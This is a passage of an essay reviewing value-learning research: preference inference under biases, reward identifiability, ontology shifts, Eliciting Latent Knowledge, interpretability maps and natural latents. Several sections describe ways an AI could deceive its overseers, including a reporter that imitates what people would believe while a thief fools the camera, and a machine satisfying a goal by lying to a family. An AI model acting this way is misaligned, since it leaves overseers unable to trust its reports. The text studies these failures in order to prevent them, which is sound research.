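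These systems usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably misjudged the time, but a system that assumes good choices might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. One could instead have the system infer people's mistakes along with their preferences, and tell it to prefer the simplest account of both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that this won't work.

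### Many explanations of one policy

A person's *policy*, π, assigns an action to every situation the person could be in. A *planner*, *p*, is a function from reward functions to policies. It covers everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, such as skill, false beliefs and bad habits. A planner and a reward function R are *compatible* with π if *p*(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer won't help.

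In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat hers. She can call, which will almost certainly win her the money, or fold, which gives the money to Bob. She calls. She may want the money. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and think from his confident play that he holds the one better hand.

Suppose the money reward gives 1 to calling and −1 to folding, and the flattery reward gives −1 to calling and 1 to folding. A third reward gives 0 to both. If ties lead to folding, three of the possible planners work like this:

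| Planner | Money | Flattery | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | call | fold | fold |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | fold | call | fold |
| Calls whatever the reward | call | call | call |

A planner assigns one of the two actions to each of the three rewards, so there are eight possible planners. For each reward, four planners lead to calling. If all 24 pairs of a planner and a reward start out equally likely, seeing Alice call rules out twelve pairs and leaves each reward with a probability of one third, as before.

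The same holds in general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three *degenerate* pairs that fit everything a person does:

- R_π gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and the planner *p*_g takes the action with the highest reward. On this account, Alice wants only to do exactly what she does, and she never fails.
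- −R_π gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the planner −*p*_g takes the action with the lowest reward. Alice wants only to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.
- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner *p*_π produces π whatever the reward is. Alice wants nothing.

A machine that accepted the first account would conclude that Alice needs no help. If it accepted the second, it would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does. On the third, nothing it did could matter to her. The machine can't rely on caution either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

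### What the complexity theorem says

One would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude such contrived accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so K_L(*p*, R) is the length of the shortest program in the language L that outputs the pair. Their theorem is about four ways of turning a pair (*p*, R) that produces π into another pair that produces π:

- F₁(*p*, R) = (*p*_π, 0)
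- F₂(*p*, R) = (*p*_g, R_π)
- F₃(*p*, R) = (−*p*_g, −R_π)
- F₄(*p*, R) = (−*p*, −R), where −*p* is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negation

They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these operations ever adds more than *c* bits:

K_L(F_i(*p*, R)) ≤ K_L(*p*, R) + *c*, for every pair and every *i* from 1 to 4

If L is *c*-reasonable, then the complexity of each of the three degenerate pairs is within *c* bits of that of the simplest pair compatible with π, and for any compatible pair (*p*, R), the complexities of (*p*, R) and (−*p*, −R) differ by at most *c* bits.

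The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a little more code turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the code for R_π runs π and checks whether an action matches its output. Since L is *c*-reasonable, each degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest pair. Negating a pair with F₄ also adds at most *c* bits. Applying F₄ twice gives back the original pair, so it can't remove more than *c* bits either.

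Like every result about Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem depends on the choice of programming language. But in ordinary ones, finding the largest number in a list or putting a minus sign in front of something takes only a line or two, so *c* should be small.

Penalizing running time doesn't help much, because the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π takes about as long to run as π itself. Counting only the complexity of the reward would favour the zero reward, and counting only the planner's would favour *p*_g. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a pair that uses one degenerate account in half of all situations and another in the rest.

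### Whether the reasonable account is longer

The theorem doesn't show that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the correct one. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. So when *c* is 20, the correct pair could be the simplest and about a million times as likely as any degenerate pair, even though all the pairs are of "comparable" complexity.

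Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They argue that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of such effects. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine them. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, but haven't found one.

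These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but a human policy is complex too. Suppose that the shortest program for Alice's policy works by calculating how to get what she wants, with her particular biases. That program already contains the reasonable planner and reward, so including her biases adds no complexity beyond that of the policy, and the degenerate pairs can only add to the program. Similarly, few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature just because a physicist could account for the whole history of the universe with laws that list every event.

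The conjecture may still be true. Because brains evolved, it would be surprising if the shortest description of a brain divided neatly into preferences and a method for pursuing them. But this is a guess about brains, which the theorem does not support.

### A reward and its negation

The result about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture. If Alice is fairly good at getting money, her behavior is equally consistent with her hating money and being just as bad at avoiding it. A machine that acted on the second interpretation would try to make her poor.

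The account with the minus signs need not be longer than the ordinary one. If it needed two extra signs of four bits each, the odds would be 2⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of the ordinary account. But we can write it without extra signs by making the planner look for the lowest number instead of the highest, and by putting a minus in the reward function where the ordinary one has a plus. In a language with equally short words for "highest" and "lowest", the two accounts can be the same length. A language with a shorter word for "highest" would favour the ordinary account, but only because its designer chose to make that word shorter.

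This is the same difficulty as with green and grue, except that here it is even harder to say that one account is more natural, because losing money is about as natural a property as gaining it. More evidence from behaviour can't help, since the two accounts agree about what Alice would do in every situation.

### Adding assumptions about people

People usually have no trouble telling whether a friend likes money. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong later called inferring preferences "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could borrow these assumptions from people without deriving them from first principles.

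For example, *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that people are right when they say they regret something. Speaking is part of Alice's policy, so her words are not a new kind of evidence. If she says "I wish I had folded", the account on which she wants nothing also predicts that she says it. Adding the sentence to the data therefore doesn't help, as with Putnam's "just more theory". The assumption has to work as a constraint, so that a pair is acceptable only if its reward is lower for the things Alice says she regrets. Even then, people sometimes lie about their regrets or misjudge them.

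The machine could also look inside the agent. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the first part as the reward function. The program can be far shorter than the reward function it finds, so a normative assumption doesn't have to describe human values. But Armstrong says this program would find nothing in a human brain and return a reward of zero.

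If Alice ran on readable code, inspecting it would help us infer her preferences. Her program might calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, in which case she seems to want money. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is *below* one half, in which case she seems to want Bob to win. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this inference relies on the variables meaning what their names suggest. Brain states have no names, so someone would first have to decide which of them are about cards, which is the problem of interpretation that Lewis started with.

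Shah and colleagues tried two less demanding assumptions on simulated agents moving around a grid. One was that the agent is close to optimal, which rules out the interpretation that it always does the worst thing. The other was that the agent's rewards are already known in some tasks, so a system can learn its biases there before inferring its rewards in other tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network used to imitate the agent's planning was so inaccurate that an exact model of a rational agent, even a slightly wrong one, worked better still.

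In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the model of planning and train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. The system came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test and also worked on simulated robot tasks. The method requires the example rewards to be correct, and it requires people to behave in the same kind of way in the examples as they do later. An experimenter can provide correct rewards by telling someone which object to pick up, but nobody has a list of them for a whole human life.

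### Recent results on identifying rewards

Most recent work on the *identifiability* of rewards, which asks what behaviour can reveal about them in principle, assumes a planner from the start. A common choice is the *Boltzmann* planner, which takes better actions more often. For a single choice like Alice's,

P(call) / P(fold) = exp(β × [R(call) − R(fold)])

where β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Suppose she calls 73 per cent of the time in hands like this one. The exponent is then about 1. If β is 1, calling is better by 1, and if β is 10, it is better by only 0.1. If β were −1, *folding* would be better by 1. Researchers exclude the negated reward by assuming that β is positive, not by observing it.

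Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then reveals the reward only up to a *potential*, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for a very general class of situations and actions. Let Φ give any number to each situation, and let γ be the weight a person gives to the next step compared with this one. The person will behave in the same way if we replace R with

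R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ × (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ(*s*)

If γ is 1, this is like giving someone 10 points for entering a café and taking them back when the person leaves. The points don't affect where it is best to go, but they can matter once the world changes. If someone locks the café, so that a person who tries to enter stays in the street, R′ still gives 10 points for every attempt. A person with that reward might keep pushing at the door forever, while a person with the original reward would walk away.

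Simplicity may be more useful once the planner is fixed, because the zero reward then no longer fits every policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that fit a given policy under a fixed planner and chooses among them by preferring simple ones, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. This choice is much more like the choice between addition and quaddition.

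Other results replace the exact planner with weaker assumptions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several imperfect people and assume a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. They rule out any reward on which a person would have fallen short by more than that person's limit. If the people vary enough, the remaining rewards can come close to those that would remain after observing someone known to behave optimally, even if nobody in the group does. But someone has to supply the limits, and the method needs a further rule to exclude rewards that are the same for every action, because nobody can fall short on them.

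In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like. If we assume only that a person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, an observer can eventually learn from their choices which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. If the person instead becomes a Boltzmann planner with a known β, an observer who fixes the sum of the rewards can also estimate their sizes.

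Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, come closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they ask whether an observer can detect a bias at all. For example, a diner might choose between two restaurants where 80 and 60 per cent of the meals are good, but notice only half of the good ones, so that the restaurants seem good 40 and 30 per cent of the time. An unbiased diner whose restaurants really are good 40 and 30 per cent of the time will make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both diners start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which diner is biased.

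Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making every meal at one restaurant bad for a while. An unbiased diner will learn to go elsewhere. A diner who already loves the restaurant and has a strong enough confirmation bias will explain away the bad meals and keep coming back, so the observer can tell the two apart. But this doesn't identify a diner who overlooks half of the good meals, because that diner notices every bad one. The experiment also works only if the observer knows what kind of bias to look for, since an unrestricted planner could produce any reaction to the bad meals from any reward.

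These results show that behaviour can reveal a good deal about rewards once someone has restricted the planner, and that how much it reveals depends on the restriction. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study of the assumptions behind such methods, concludes that it will never be realistic to remove all ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

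### Simplicity with charity

Alice's case raises a problem familiar from Lewis. We can describe her as wanting Bob to win if we also change the beliefs about the cards that we attribute to her. The two changes cancel out, as they did for the donor and the hospital. Lewis's model is more restrictive than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it assumes that everyone maximises expected value, while theirs allows any planner. Even with that restriction, Lewis didn't think that fit and naturalness were enough. He also required charity, the principle that we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that are reasonable given their lives.

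Charity excludes all three degenerate accounts. It isn't reasonable to want only to do whatever one does, or to fail at everything one tries, and someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to pick up the cards. Naturalness would exclude only some of them. R_π is very unnatural, because its definition must include Alice's whole policy, but a reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be. Charity also settles the choice between a reward and its negation, since most people have good reasons to want money and hardly any have reasons to want to be poor.

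In effect, charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A human interpreter already has views about what is reasonable, but a machine has to acquire them. It could try to learn them from people's judgements about one another, but those judgements are also behaviour, which the machine would need assumptions to interpret. Charity also works best for people who are roughly reasonable. We can use it to infer that the student who missed the deadline didn't want to miss it. It is less clear what to infer about someone who gambles every night and says each morning that they want to stop, because people disagree about whether the gambling or the regret shows what the person really wants.

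## Carrying values to a new world model by the shortest map

A machine that had worked out what Alice wants would still store the answer in terms of its own world model, which it might later replace with a better one. Suppose its programmers want it to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum theory with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines which states of the room are better. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says that goals will go "hideously wrong" if a system's world model changes but the definitions of its goals do not.

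De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the source of the temperature example, was the first formal treatment of the problem. It proposes finding a translation map that lets the old and new models predict each other as well as possible. The map, T, takes each state *s* of the new model to a state of the old one. If the old goal gave each old state *x* a value U(*x*), the machine can value *s* at U(T(*s*)), so its new goal depends on T.

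### Valuing things that may not exist

Human values raise the same difficulty, which the AI researcher John Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*. People value things in their own models of the world, and they infer many of these things without observing them. *The pointers problem distilled*, a short summary by another writer, gives the example of someone else's experience of happiness. People would still care about happy beings even if quantum mechanics turned out to be completely wrong. A machine can't just aim at people's estimates of how happy others are, because it would then count suffering as acceptable whenever nobody could see it.

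Some of the things people value may not exist. Wentworth imagines someone who wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. A world model without ghosts has no state that T could correctly translate as "the ghosts are happy". If T translates every state as one without happy ghosts, no action serves the goal better than any other. But if we choose T to fit what the family has said about its ghosts over the years, T might translate "the ghosts are happy" as "the family believes that the ghosts are happy", and the machine could achieve that by lying to them.

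Depression is an easier case. Many psychologists think it may be a group of symptoms that cause one another rather than a single underlying condition. If they are right, T can translate "less depressed" as something like "having fewer and milder symptoms", which preserves most of what people wanted. The family might also find something else to care about once they knew there were no ghosts, but they would probably want to think about it first, and no choice of T can replace that thinking.

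### Choosing the shortest accurate map

Reference magnetism suggests a way to choose T when the things people value do exist. Suppose people have already described some situations in the old terms, for instance by saying whether a diamond is in a room. Each candidate map gets the score

score(T) = error(T) + λ × length(T)

where error(T) is the number of these known cases that T gets wrong, and length and λ work as they did for interpretations. The machine adopts the map with the lowest score.

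Choosing the shortest map excludes many absurd ones. For example, one map translates everything correctly until 2100 and after that translates "diamond" as "glass". It fits every case so far, but its definition has to mention the date and the exception, so it is longer than the correct map's definition. However, the correct map may also have rivals that don't need exceptions.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) describes such a rival. In its example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* takes video from the vault's camera and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the machine follows the plan. People look at the predicted video, and the machine learns to choose plans whose video looks good to them. Some of these plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly,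 the predictor must also have predicted the theft, although the video doesn't show it.

The report therefore adds a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* turns the predictor's states into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where there is diamond and checks whether they are in the room.
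- The *human simulator* looks only at the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator agree on all the training cases, because people know the truth there. When a plan deceives people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If training produces the simulator, the machine will still have a reason to choose plans that deceive people.

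In effect, the simulator interprets "the diamond is in the room" as "people would think that the diamond is in the room". Its answers fit everything people have said about the training cases, and its definition contains nothing as arbitrary as a date.

The simulator even fits the answers better than the translator if people sometimes make mistakes, because it predicts the mistakes too. Suppose the translator takes 20,000 bits, the simulator takes 30,000, and people give the wrong answer in one case out of 200. An efficient list of exceptions to correct the translator takes about 0.045 bits per case. The translator and its list have the shorter total until there are about 220,000 cases, and after that the simulator does. Collecting more answers of the same quality therefore makes the outcome worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few answers that influence the reporter unusually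 strongly, then rechecking them or throwing them out. This seems feasible if the translator would have the shorter total without them.

They also try to collect cases that separate the two reporters. Someone could secretly tamper with the camera in a way that other people watching the video would miss, then say truthfully what happened. But a reporter could pass this test by looking for every trick a human could think of, and still miss those that rely on physics no human understands. People could use AI to learn more physics, but a predictor might learn it with far fewer resources than it would take to explain it to them. They could instead adopt whatever model predicts the video best, but that model may have no variable for diamonds.

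### The report's simplicity proposals

The translator could be longer than the simulator, even though it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. The simulator's length depends only on people, but the translator's also depends on the predictor, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated the translation could become.

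The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor models individual cells. People in this world can't see cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The translator must contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and the simulator must contain people's expectations about how the objects behave.

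Suppose there are five kinds of object, each an irregular pattern in a square *n* cells wide. A translator that records these patterns takes about 5*n*² bits. If a model of people's expectations takes 10,000 bits, the translator is shorter for squares up to 44 cells wide. For squares 1,000 cells wide, the translator takes five million bits, although people's expectations about the objects may be no more complicated.

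The same thing happened in Williams's Pythagorean worlds, where each extra layer of matter made the definition of "cat" longer but did not change the lists of numbers. The simulator is a more dangerous rival than those lists because it would keep giving sensible answers in new cases until one of them deceived people.

The report also considers penalizing the time a reporter takes. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, but the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. The penalty might fail if the predictor had ten trillion variables and the translator had to read many of them, while human reasoning about the training videos was fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the others and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could give the translator a lasting advantage.

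A reporter's use of the predicted video might also reveal that it isn't the translator. The predictor computes the video last, so we could penalize reporters that rely on later parts of its computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has determined that the thief takes the diamond. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. The predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the thief takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it has either a true answer or an answer people will believe could therefore finish sooner than the translator.

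Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The translator is specific to one predictor and would produce nonsense with another, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. But someone could add a clause to the simulator that makes it answer nonsensically unless it detects the original predictor. The clause makes the simulator worse by a disjunction, as Lewis said of quaddition, but it may be short even if the predictor is large, just as the rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines to state however many cells there are.

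These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The report rejects a method if it would fail in any conceivable case, because the aim is to find methods that keep working however capable AI systems become. A preference for short maps could fail by this standard and still select the translator in most real systems. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that some method works in every case.

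In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better methods. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. The type closest to reference magnetism compresses the predictor's state into the shortest summary that is enough to answer a large set of questions, and shows the reporter only that summary. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who submitted it. The hope is that the summary would include the diamond and omit the details of the video. But the shortest summary would leave out everything that makes no difference to people's beliefs, and one way to write it is to run the human simulator and record its conclusions. The Center isn't sure that any machine could compute this summary in practice, and expects a real one to use direct translation in some places and imitation of people in others.

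*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it which standard applies each time, and later asking for the answers that an ideal evaluator would accept. The paper cites evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge they don't reliably express, including findings that they can estimate whether their own answers are correct. But a model could extend the pattern in its training to an evaluator who knows all the facts, or to one who is only slightly harder to deceive than the best evaluator in training. Both fit the training cases, so the method still relies on the model to generalize in the right way.

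### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have a similar problem when they ask which algorithm a network uses. Under one standard, *causal abstraction*, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state.

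For example, a language model might complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and then Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". An algorithm for this task could record whether the two names come up again in the same order, and then choose a name accordingly. To test whether the model matches this algorithm, researchers run it on one sentence, replace the part of its state thought to hold this record with the corresponding part from a run on another sentence, and check whether the prediction changes as it would in the algorithm.

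Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is empty if we allow every reversible map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer of the network.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
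- The network has enough layers and spare neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers.

Given these assumptions, the network implements *any* algorithm that gives the same answers. Each input produces a different state inside the network, so a complicated enough map can be used to identify the input from that state and assign the value the algorithm would have had. As in the "first model" argument, the match exists only because someone constructed it to fit.

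In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also found good matches in networks that couldn't do the task. They gave a small network two pairs of items and asked whether the pairs were of the same kind, with equal items in both or unequal items in both. With the most complicated map, an untrained network with random connections matched an algorithm for this task in over 80 per cent of tests. Untrained language models matched the algorithm for Juana and Kristi almost perfectly.

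These maps aren't completely general. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the match was poor, so at least some of the success came from memorising names. There is also some support for preferring short maps, because the length of the map seems to reflect something about the network. As one of the language models learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, and the simplest kind, a linear map, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But the researchers know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. We had the same trouble choosing between a short definition of value and an accurate one.

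One could avoid the trade-off by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a nonlinear map. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is more than one map even for one network and one algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also shows that linear maps can be badly wrong.

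Suppose one part of a network's state depends on whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and another part affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. The network never uses the first part to choose the verb. But a linear map can combine the two, so that swapping in the value for "woman" makes the network continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". The network then appears to implement the absurd rule that women take plural verbs.

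The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. A language model answered that 27 and 64 make 91. The researchers found a map that seemed to locate the carried 1, so removing the 1 should change the answer to 81. But when they deleted that part of the model's state, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly seems to use that part. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part. The map was only slightly more complicated than the rotations researchers ordinarily use, adding a table of four numbers.

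Besides fit and length, a test like this requires the network to use the states the map reads. This is a causal constraint, like the one many philosophers proposed in reply to Putnam. It would help against these false maps, but not against the human simulator. The human simulator reads the predicted video, and the predictor certainly uses the states that produce that video.

### Whose vocabulary counts

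Which of the two reporters is shorter also depends on the base vocabulary we describe them in. We could use the terms of physics, the machine's own concepts or human words.

| Base vocabulary | What is true | What people would say | Shorter map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Short for diamonds, enormous for suffering | Long for both | The truth for diamonds, perhaps not for suffering |
| The machine's concepts | Short if the machine has the concept | Short if the machine already predicts people | Either |
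| Human words | "The diamond is in the room" | "People would say that the diamond is in the room" | The truth |

Lewis would measure length in physical terms. A diamond consists of carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, which takes much less space to define than a model of human judgement. Suffering, like pleasure, would need an enormous definition. A program that predicts when people would say that someone is suffering could be shorter, because it needn't mention atoms. The shortest map in physical terms might therefore be right for diamonds but wrong for much of what people care about most. A deeper layer of matter could also change the result, as in the Pythagorean worlds.

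The map's length could instead be measured in the machine's own concepts, since the map has to start from the machine's states anyway. If the predictor has a single variable for whether the diamond is in the room, the translator only has to read it. But a predictor that has learned a lot about people probably also has a good model of what they would say, and a simulator that reused this model could be very short too. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility but don't make it their main example, because they think the simulator could be selected even without reusing such a model. If both maps are only a few symbols long, which one is shorter could depend on an accident of how the machine stores its concepts. And if the machine later reorganised its concepts, the same calculation might give its goal a different referent.

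Measured in human words, the right map is nearly always the shortest, because adding "people would say that" makes any sentence longer. This is Williams's parochial eligibility, and it gives the right answer for suffering as easily as for diamonds. But people have no words for most of the machine's internal states, so they can't write the map in this vocabulary. They could compare "the diamond is in the room" with "people would say that the diamond is in the room" only if they already knew which reporter gave which answer, which is what they were trying to find out. Christiano and colleagues hope that the right translation might be obvious once found, but they want an account of how people would recognise it.

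The invariance theorem doesn't help here either, because its guarantee depends on the length of an interpreter between the two languages. An interpreter for human words, written in the machine's concepts, would have to define "diamond" in those concepts, so it would contain the translation we are looking for. We could ignore the choice between the machine's vocabulary and ours only if the two maps' lengths differed by more than twice the interpreter's length, so the simulator would have to be at least about three times as long as the translator.

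The choice would matter less if machines and people had mostly the same concepts, and Wentworth's work on *natural latents* tries to establish when they must. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that an advanced machine will pick out dogs and chairs by much the same features as people do, but will also invent its own concepts for fundamental physics and for special purposes, as people invented the pawn for chess. It isn't clear whether the machine would share a concept like fairness. People can't see that a bargain is fair the way they can see that something is a chair, and they may have the concept largely because they have to live with one another. A machine without that need might have no short way to define fairness, but it would still have to predict what people call fair in order to predict what they do. In the machine's vocabulary, the human simulator could then be the shorter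 map for value words, even if the direct translator is shorter for diamonds.

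## Concepts that different learners share

For Lewis, a property is natural because of what the world is like, whether or not anyone thinks about it. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is about learners, and it has three parts, which he explains in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The first is that most of the detail in any small region of the world makes no difference far away, so a short summary of the region is enough to predict distant things. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are mostly the concepts people already use. For example, a full water bottle contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a machine that had to predict where a thrown bottle would land would presumably use something like those six numbers too.

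A property can be natural in one of these two senses but not in the other. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature, although they consist of different things. A definition of temperature in terms of particles would be long and disjunctive, so temperature ranks low on Lewis's scale, but anyone who wants to predict how ovens, engines or stars behave needs the concept. Conversely, a property of the smallest particles could be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense even if no learner ever detected it. If shared concepts could replace Lewis's natural properties in a theory of reference, it would no longer make a difference to the theory whether there are further layers of matter below the quarks.

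Wentworth notes, as part of his evidence, that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits, and every way of sorting them into two groups is a possible meaning of "apple". A child who gave all these meanings an equal chance would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one, so babies must favour a few candidates before they hear the word. This conclusion is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that a machine would favour the same candidates. Babies and their parents have very similar brains, and the preference might come from their brains rather than from the apples.

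### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one learner's concepts must be available to another. The theorem concerns *latent variables*, which are things a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of bent coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone picks a coin and flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. Call the two records X₁ and X₂, and let L be the kind of coin. L meets two conditions, the second very nearly:

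- *Mediation*: L accounts for everything that connects the two records. Monday's flips help to predict Tuesday's only by revealing the kind of coin, so they are no help to someone who already knows it. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
- *Redundancy*: either record is enough to work out L. Each head multiplies the odds on the first kind by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so even 6 heads in 10 flips give odds of 81 to 1, and 1,000 flips leave practically no doubt. In symbols, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

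A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Monday's complete record meets only one. It mediates trivially, because someone who has it can't learn anything more about it from Tuesday's flips. But it isn't redundant, because no one can work out the order of heads and tails on Monday from Tuesday's flips. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. One can measure it in any small region, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about distant molecules from the molecules in that region.

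Suppose a person explains the flips by L, and a machine explains them by some other latent variable, M. Suppose also that L and M both mediate between the two records. The theorem is that every such M determines L if and only if L is also redundant.

To prove the "if" part, suppose that L is redundant but M doesn't determine it. Then for some value of M, the coin could be of either kind. Given that value, Monday's record might indicate the first kind, and Tuesday's might indicate the second. Because M mediates, the records are independent given M, so they would sometimes indicate different kinds for the same coin. But redundancy means that they always indicate the same kind, so M must determine L.

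To prove the "only if" part, suppose one machine uses Monday's complete record, X₁, as its latent variable, and another uses Tuesday's, X₂. Both records mediate, so the theorem allows both choices. If M determines L whichever mediator M is, then X₁ and X₂ each determine L, as redundancy requires. It also follows that if two learners both have natural latents for the same records, each learner's variable determines the other's.

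The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the "if" part with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. L is now the side that came up more often on Monday. Tuesday's flips usually have the same majority, except when the coin is nearly fair. On average they leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Monday's majority, where 1 bit would be complete ignorance. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about twice that, or 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, about a third of that limit.

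In this example the majority is nearly redundant but doesn't mediate, because 510 heads and 990 heads on Monday are both majorities yet lead to very different predictions for Tuesday. The bias does mediate, and both days give roughly the same estimate of it. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent, although neither day's flips could show whether it is 0.61 or 0.62.

### What the theorem leaves open

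The theorem assumes that the person and the machine give the same probabilities to everything in the two records. This assumption rules out many of the deviant interpretations that Lewis used naturalness to rule out. If one learner expects future emeralds to be green and another expects them to be grue, the theorem doesn't apply to them, so it can't explain why a machine would expect green.

If the learners agree in their predictions, however, their choice of words makes no difference. Suppose the machine writes "hails" for heads on Monday and for tails on Tuesday. Its records contain the same information as the person's, so the kind of coin is still a natural latent. This is an advantage over definition length, which could rank green and grue in the opposite order if the base vocabulary changed.

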